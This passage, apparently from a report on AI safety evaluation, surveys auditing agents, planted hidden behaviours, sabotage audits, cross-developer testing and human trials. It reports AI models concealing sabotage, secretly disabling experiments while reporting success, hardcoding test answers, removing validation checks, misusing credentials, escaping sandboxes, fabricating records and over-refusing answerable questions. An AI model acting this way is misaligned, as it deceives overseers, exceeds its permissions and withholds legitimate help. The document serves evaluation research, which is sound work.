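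The red-teaming agent's seven successes also depended on people reviewing a large number of possibly concerning conversations. A reader commenting on the post identified two of the missed behaviours as deliberate underperformance in research and writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem, and considered them among the most dangerous of the ten. The evaluation agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, which a fixed suite is also likely to leave out.

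### What AuditBench's agents found and missed

A handful of models gives little basis for comparing methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training used good examples of not confessing, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. With one model for each combination, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

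The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess matched. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a set of conversations that another auditing agent had already produced | 30.9% |
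| Chat and a tool that adjusts the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and one of three tools that take the model out of its usual question-and-answer format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, with a second model writing varied prompts for it | 51.6–58.0% |

The three format tools did not help the agent when it worked alone, because it used them badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of them, the agent never tried it. When a second model wrote the prompts, the same tools were the best in the study. The auditor can therefore be under-elicited too, and a weak result may reflect the auditor's instructions more than the model it is examining.

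How the researchers had trained the model affected success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but in 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The best tool reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on the other two groups. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than ordinary chat.

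Access to a model's internals helped only in some cases. Tools that read or modify internal signals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. In individual cases they made a large difference. Agents with chat alone found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, while agents with a tool that translates internal signals into readable topics found it in 8. But agents with the best format tools found it in 15 without access to internals.

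The agents also missed behaviours when they had the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool detected internal signals about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew far more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agents misread it as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

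An existing list of findings could even narrow the search. Agents that had read the other auditor's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Agents with the summaries were better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

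These rates help us interpret a search that finds nothing. Such a result may reflect a weak searcher, as Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GreyZone*. If the initial probability that a model has a hidden behaviour is 50%, finding nothing with the best tool on the easiest models would lower it to 12%, while finding nothing with the average tool on the hardest models would lower it only to 44%. Nobody knows which figure applies to a real model, because nobody knows how the model might have acquired the behaviour.

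Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow training leaves concentrated traces in a model. But the experiment also made detection harder by using a small agent with only 25,000 tokens, far fewer than the millions that AISI allows in cyber tests. The success rates are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much an audit of a commercial model would find.

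### A blind test of a working audit

Anthropic researchers have also tested a version of the audit the company runs before releasing a model (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 conversations from some 700 starting scenarios. Bowman, who has the same role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

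He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The auditing agent's own report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur.

The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent, and had nearly always scored those conversations correctly. But it then reduced thousands of conversations to an average and a summary, which hid the evidence from anyone who relied on the summary. If ten conversations out of 2,100 each score 9 points higher than normal, the average rises by only 0.04 points. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

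All five models in the experiment behaved more erratically than the commercial Claude models, an unusual difficulty that helped to hide the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the commercial one. But the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The result supports confidence that an audit with human review would catch open sabotage, but not that it would catch a model that sabotages subtly or behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

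### Petri and Bloom

The agent in that experiment was an internal version of Petri, which Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. Petri takes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools that the target model can call and makes up their results. According to Anthropic's description of the tool, the auditor can also roll a conversation back to an earlier point and continue it differently. A third model, the judge, scores the finished conversations. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

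Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditor models to run 181 seed instructions on every target, and three judges from different companies scored the resulting 362 conversations per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4, from xAI, stood out for deceiving users. It would take a drastic step nobody had asked for, then misrepresent it when questioned. A suite that scored initiative and honesty in separate tests could easily miss that combination.

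The scores are only useful for comparing models, because a model's average depends on how many of the 181 instructions give it a chance to misbehave in a particular way. Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary.

In the same release, researchers tried to make the conversations more realistic, because many models recognise Petri's scenarios as tests. They added a filter that sent implausible auditor messages back for rewriting, and they revised the seed instructions by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. The changes also reduced some models' unrequested drastic actions, but this drop may partly reflect a weaker probe rather than better behaviour. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had not noticed the opportunity to act, which now came later and amid more routine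 material.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test recent models from six developers. They invented situations in which an agent's failure would do harm, ran them on the models and read the results. In one scenario, an AI agent working on a research project at an AI company has objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment's key step, let the experiment run and reported success. It admitted this only when a simulated colleague asked direct questions.

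Lynch and colleagues then ran that scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorisation in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stopped or changed the experiment in 13 runs and told the team.

These counts are not a ranking of the models. The researchers refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and another version might have brought out the same behaviour in other models. By the rule of three, a model that showed no concealed interference in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 15%. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference about as often in the other eight, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether suspicion affected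 its behaviour.

The frequency of this failure in real use is the probability that a situation like this arises, multiplied by the probability that the model fails when it does. The experiment estimates the second probability at 11 in 20 for one carefully chosen situation and provides no information about the first, so the counts don't give that frequency either. In the earlier sum of risks, such a finding shows that some f_i is above zero, but not how large it is.

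Petri searches widely, while Anthropic's other open-source tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in depth by generating many scenarios for it. Bloom suits the later stages of the loop, when a searcher wants to test how far a suspicion holds. Petri 3.0 connects the two tools. Anthropic says it also has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and real harness. The company handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the move in May. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a more realistic version of Petri, adapted by government testers, that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

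### Two developers test each other's models

A developer's own testers may share the assumptions of the people who built its evaluation suite, so in June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's part of the exercise. Anthropic's main tool was an auditing agent that held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would often help simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs when the models' system prompts encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most measures. Every model except o3 showed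 some sycophancy.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In hallucination tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful.

The exercise produced only modest evidence that the companies' own suites had left out something serious. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. The tests it singled out as new covered unusual areas, such as whistleblowing and quasi-spiritual talk in very long conversations. Agreement between two developers is reassuring if their searches were independent, but less so if both teams have similar ideas about what can go wrong.

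Tests also carry over imperfectly from one developer's models to another's. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that red-teamers had devised against OpenAI's own models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. Its main harness, built for Claude, passed tool calls as plain text, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6% of conversations. Bowman and colleagues think this complicated their tests of deception and self-preservation but did not substantially change the findings on misuse and sycophancy.

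The search method also affected how the models ranked. In the long conversations, o3 resisted misuse about as well as the Claude models or better. A second agent, which made many short attempts without a list of scenarios, found no such advantage for o3.

### Conversations that develop over many turns

Some of the failures in the exchange took time to appear. When a simulated user expressed what seemed to be delusions, the models usually began by disagreeing and suggesting professional help, but became encouraging after the user had ignored this for a few turns. A test that scored only the first reply would have missed this failure.

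Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 respond appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single requests that involve clear risk. It tests longer conversations separately because a model's behaviour can change as a user shares more context. In a November 2026 research paper reported by Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. In one of the paper's examples, a user gradually builds up a romance scam while claiming to help a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the intention to exploit vulnerable people.

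Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Evaluators should also count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals but would not help people who need it.

Failing a whole conversation for one bad reply can lower a model's score substantially. If a model handled 98.6% of replies well and its errors were independent, it would get through 20 replies without an error only 75% of the time. Real errors are not independent. Pressure can build up over a conversation, or the added context can make the user's purpose clearer, so single-turn scores cannot be converted into conversation scores. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models on single prompts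 and on conversations. The two scores differed by more than 15 points for eight models, some of which did better on single prompts and others in conversations.

An AI judge must still decide which replies are bad. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such judges can overlook harmful information or rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning. A longer conversation gives the judge more chances to make these mistakes.

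### Turning findings into fixed tests

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in how it measures alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. It uses fixed tests for known problems, monitors its models in use, and gives auditor agents considerable computing power to look for failures that are too rare for routine monitoring to catch or that need conditions its tests don't include. The agents change a task or its surroundings, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt.

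Targeted probing and red-teaming have revealed models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing validation checks that stood in the way. Models have also tried to get out of a restricted environment to recover lost data, and have made up replacement records without telling the user. They did all of this while pursuing ordinary tasks, so a suite that tested only for hostile intentions might have missed it.

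When the agents' findings expose a gap in the suite, OpenAI checks them and builds fixed tests, which it uses to compare models and try out remedies. OpenAI thus directly confirms that searches find properties its suite had omitted. But it does not report how many gaps they found, how many attempts each finding took or what share of the findings held up when checked. It plans to publish more results as the work matures.

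A fixed test gives evaluators a rate they can compare across models, which a search cannot. But a test can become outdated. OpenAI notes that one generation of models may take an environment for real while the next recognises it as artificial. The resulting error can make models look either better or worse than they are. In one OpenAI study, models that often engaged in metagaming, meaning reasoning about how they are graded or overseen, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made those models look worse than they were, though models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. Once a developer trains against a new test, training also rewards the property it measures, and untested properties are again at risk of neglect.

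### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

If two methods search the same model, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose an evaluation suite finds 20 kinds of failure in a model and a red team finds 15, of which 6 are on both lists. The red team found 6 of the suite's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the kinds that exist, its 15 are 30% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, if the methods find n₁ and n₂ kinds and share m, the estimate is

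N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Together the two methods have seen 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 kinds, or 58% of the estimated total, and 21 remain unseen.

The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 75 with 4 shared kinds and 30 with 10. A standard correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 47, with an approximate 95% range from the 29 already seen to about 67.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the methods are independent. Suppose there are another 30 kinds of failure that appear only after days of work, and neither the suite nor the red team runs anything that long. The counts of 20, 15 and 6 don't change, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 80. The same bias occurs in a milder form whenever failures that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. If p and q are the chances that the suite and the red team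 find a given kind, with averages p̄ and q̄ over all N kinds, then in large samples

N̂ ≈ N / (1 + cov(p, q) / (p̄ q̄)).

The covariance, cov(p, q), is positive when the same things are easy for both methods to find, and the estimate is then too low. Most current methods work poorly on subtle or rare behaviours, models that conceal what they do and models that recognise tests, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

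The estimate can also be too high if a developer tells its red team to avoid whatever the suite already covers, because the overlap is then small by design. To get a usable figure, the developer would have to let the red team search freely and compare the lists afterwards.

Someone must also decide when two failures are of the same kind. Counting the suite's "deception" and the red team's "fabricated records" as a match, for example, raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also covers only the number of kinds, not their frequency or severity. The 21 unseen kinds could be trivial, or one of them could account for most of the risk.

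### The searcher's idea of harm

Both lists in a capture-recapture estimate contain only things that somebody recognised as failures. Gaikwad argues that automation does not remove this limit, even though automated attackers beat human red-teamers on standard benchmarks. People usually notice that a harm is missing from a list because they know a setting where it matters.

Gaikwad draws comparisons with cryptography and medicine. For years, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often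 in Black patients as in white patients. In both fields, the original tests were sound for the cases they covered, and people found the problems by looking beyond those cases.

Gaikwad tested whether something similar affects AI models by machine-translating 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English-language benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English requests and to 35 of the 375 translated ones (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 770 such experiments.

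In this study, a single independent researcher tested one small model and used another small model to judge which answers were unsafe. No Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind one of the highest rates. Zero failures in 75 English requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Gaikwad presents the result as proof that the gap exists and does not claim to measure its size or separate its causes, which may include translation and judging errors.

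The experiment supports a narrower claim than the accompanying argument. Every request came from the English list, so the results concern familiar harms in untested languages and cannot show that the list omits harms specific to other societies. After a person decided to vary the language, an automated pipeline found the failures in about two hours on a laptop. This fits Gaikwad's proposal to judge red-teaming separately on how efficiently it searches a stated set of harms, where automation does well, and how quickly it adds uncatalogued harms to that set.

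Gaikwad also says it would count against the argument if an automated attacker that started from an English-centred list found harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do, or if incident-reporting systems picked up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English. At present, the databases that record AI failures draw mostly on English-language news, so even developers who build tests from incidents are likely to hear about some harms late or not at all.

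## Trials with human participants

When an auditing agent plays the user, it decides what the user types, and nobody acts on the reply. Some properties of a model depend on what people type and how they act on the replies, including how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory, whether its medical advice leads to sensible decisions, how far it changes people's minds and how much they come to rely on it. Researchers can measure these only by watching people use the model.

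### What a test of the model alone leaves out

An uplift study estimates the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it).

A test of the model alone measures neither probability. To benefit from a model, a person usually has to tell it what it needs to know, get a correct answer, and then recognise and follow that answer. If nobody could succeed without the model, then

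P(success with the model) = P(user gives enough information) × P(model then answers correctly) × P(user follows the answer).

An exam for models measures only how often a model answers correctly when it has enough information. Suppose it does so 95% of the time, but users give enough information 60% of the time and follow a correct answer 60% of the time. Users then succeed in only 34% of cases. In practice, some people succeed without the model, so a trial needs a control group.

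Evaluation suites mostly use cheaper substitutes for trials with human participants. Exam questions state all the relevant facts, which a real user would have to supply. AI judges score individual replies without measuring what a person would do next. Simulated users, which are models prompted to behave like people, take part in a conversation but may not behave as real users do.

### Medical advice

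*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what medical benchmarks miss because they start from a case that somebody has already written up. Bean, Parsons and colleagues measured the consequences in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 participants in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R. The control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

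The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. A Reuters report, Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), gives these results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right action no more often than the control group. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that they were worse at identifying conditions. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes the control group as 76% more likely to identify the correct conditions. Taken literally, that would mean the control group identified them up to 61% of the time. If the figure is an odds ratio, as is common in trial reports, the control group did so at most about 48% of the time.

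The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and that its replies mixed good and poor recommendations. One participant described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model recommended lying down in a dark room.

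The second participant left out an important detail, but the model could have asked how the headache compared with earlier ones. An exam question that supplies every detail cannot test whether a model asks for missing ones. A single-reply test would therefore have suggested that these models were excellent at diagnosis, though it would also have shown that they recommended the wrong action in over 40% of cases even with all the facts.

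One limit of the trial is that participants acted out invented illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. Another is that the models are out of date. OpenAI told CNA Lifestyle that its current models are significantly better at health questions (*Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*). But the tested models already identified conditions correctly 95% of the time when they had the facts, so more medical knowledge could not have closed most of the gap in diagnosis. Models that ask better questions and give clearer recommendations might close most of it.

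### Simulated users as substitutes

Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated users did better than the real participants and did not accurately reflect their behaviour, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. A developer who relied on the simulations would have overestimated how much the models helped people.

Simulated users cause similar problems outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

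The error that simulated users introduce varies in size and direction, which makes it harder to correct. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Using a different model to play the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so a suite that uses them may be least accurate for people whom developers already tend to overlook.

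People also put in less effort than simulated users. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated experiment with real people and found very different results, partly because people settled for text that was good enough.

These findings matter for the long-conversation tests and auditing agents described earlier, which also use a model in place of a person. A harmful reply to a simulated user is still a real failure by the tested model, but the share of simulated conversations that end badly is a poor estimate of the share of real conversations that would.

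### A biology trial with 153 novices

Concern that models would help novices make biological weapons rested partly on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, on which leading models had outperformed experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped novices do the physical laboratory work.

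The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI tools, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without human guidance. The tasks represented steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used non-pathogenic materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

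The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

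Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The interval includes values below 1, which would mean that access made people less successful. This estimate is the best single summary of the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

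Participants with models also progressed further before getting stuck. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Data on final success alone would not have shown this difference.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the benchmarks did not predict the outcome. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. They also suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Heavy users of the models were no more successful at growing cells than light users.

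The trial was too small to settle whether the models substantially help with the whole sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the control group's rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part. The confidence interval for the main result also extends to a ratio of 2.62, which would mean a success rate of about 17% with models.

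The trial was also run too early to provide much evidence about newer models or more skilled users. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to a model never uploaded a picture for it to examine. A determined group would have more practice and might use better tools, but it would also have to obtain the equipment and materials that the laboratory provided. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

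The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The published plan and blind judging also made it harder for anyone to influence the result.

### Persuasion

In medicine and biology, people got less help from the models than the test scores had suggested. Persuasion is different because the person being persuaded does not have to carry out a difficult task. Researchers from Oxford University, the UK's AISI and other institutions compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

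In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared this shift in agreement with the shift after a conversation about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
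| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

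The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without that restriction, it averaged 294 words per reply and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The restriction reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

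The fourth experiment measured behaviour separately because earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

A test of single replies could have shown that a model would argue for a position and could produce many claims quickly, but not how many people would change their minds or whether an expert would have persuaded more of them.

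Even a trial with people can be too short to show whether an effect lasts. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The initial effect of one conversation is therefore weak evidence of lasting influence, though the effect might be larger for people who talk to a chatbot every week.

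The experiments also used only typed conversations between strangers, and canvassers may be more persuasive face to face. The participants had volunteered for paid research, whereas a political campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes.

### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance may build up over many conversations, none of which looks harmful by itself. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied this reliance in a four-week trial with 981 adults, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). Participants were supposed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, though not all did. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, whose sycophancy soon became a public problem. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal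 or freely chosen topics.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less socially active, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. But the researchers did not control how long people talked, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people better or worse off on average.

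The comparison between text and voice better illustrates the weakness of single-reply tests. Automated classifiers rated 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. They flagged 3% of text messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, against 14% for the engaging voice. A suite that scored replies individually for warmth and respect would therefore have rated the text version best. Yet at equal daily use, people assigned to text were slightly more emotionally dependent at the end of the trial than those assigned to either voice.

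This result is suggestive but not conclusive. People assigned to voice talked for longer, and adjusting for a difference that the assignment caused can distort the comparison. The advantage of voice also disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

Averages may hide the people at greatest risk. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional signals. In the four-week trial, the average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day over a year.

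### Which way the proxies err

Model-only tests overstated how much the models helped people in both medicine and biology, but this biased safety assessments in opposite directions. Evaluators will overestimate the danger of misuse if a biology benchmark overstates what a novice can do with a model, and underestimate the danger that patients will make bad decisions if a medical exam overstates how well a chatbot guides them. They therefore have to know whether success in a test means help or harm before they can correct for the error.

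The size of the gap will also change as models do more of the task themselves. An agent that could operate laboratory equipment would depend less on the user's manual skill, and a medical chatbot that asked the right questions would depend less on what the user thought to mention. The biology trial's modest result therefore does not justify discounting future models' benchmark scores by a fixed amount.

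Tests of single replies don't measure how much a model persuades people or how much they come to rely on it, and the scores may rank two versions of a product in the wrong order. Trials with human participants can measure these effects, but a short trial can overstate or understate them. A one-day experiment overstated the long-run change in political opinion because most of the effect faded. A trial that short would tend to understate emotional dependence if dependence grows with use.

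### Cost, ethics and ageing results

Human trials are expensive. Participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours of paid laboratory time. Few developers could repeat such a trial for every new model, whereas they can rerun a benchmark in days.

Trial results also arrive late. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. New models came out during the trial, and participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month cannot wait for a trial of that length. Conversation studies are faster because each session takes minutes, but recruiting experts and following participants for months are still slow.

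Many trials must also use proxies for ethical reasons. Researchers cannot ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so Hong and colleagues used harmless substitutes. Bean and colleagues could not responsibly leave someone with a suspected brain haemorrhage to rely on a chatbot. It would also be hard to justify assigning vulnerable people to months of heavy use to test for dependence. Publication can carry risks too. AISI does not allow its persuasion transcripts to be shared with third parties, partly because they contain personal data and partly because somebody could use them to train more persuasive models.

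Trials of this size also cannot rule out rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of the 1,000 participants in a trial came to serious harm, there could still be up to 300,000 cases among 100 million users.

Occasional human trials can still make developers' cheaper tests more useful. If developers run a benchmark, a simulated-user test and a human trial on the same model, they can see how far each proxy departs from the human result. They can also record participants' progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did, to get more information from the same number of people. Trials are most needed for properties where the proxy could change a release decision, such as help with biological weapons or advice in a medical emergency. Developers would need to repeat the comparison periodically, because people get better at using AI and a correction based on one model may not fit the next.

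## Failures that came to light only in use

Developers also discover untested properties when a model fails while people are using it or while it is working with real tools and networks. These incidents show which gaps in a suite had consequences, and the developer's account may explain why the tests missed the problem. OpenAI has documented three such incidents in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update

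On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review process and what it found before the release:

- Offline tests, which involve no real users, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
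- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a release looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

No test in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy. The A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting it, because it judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added as a reward in training. A model that had learned to please people would probably score well whether or not its answers were good for them. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

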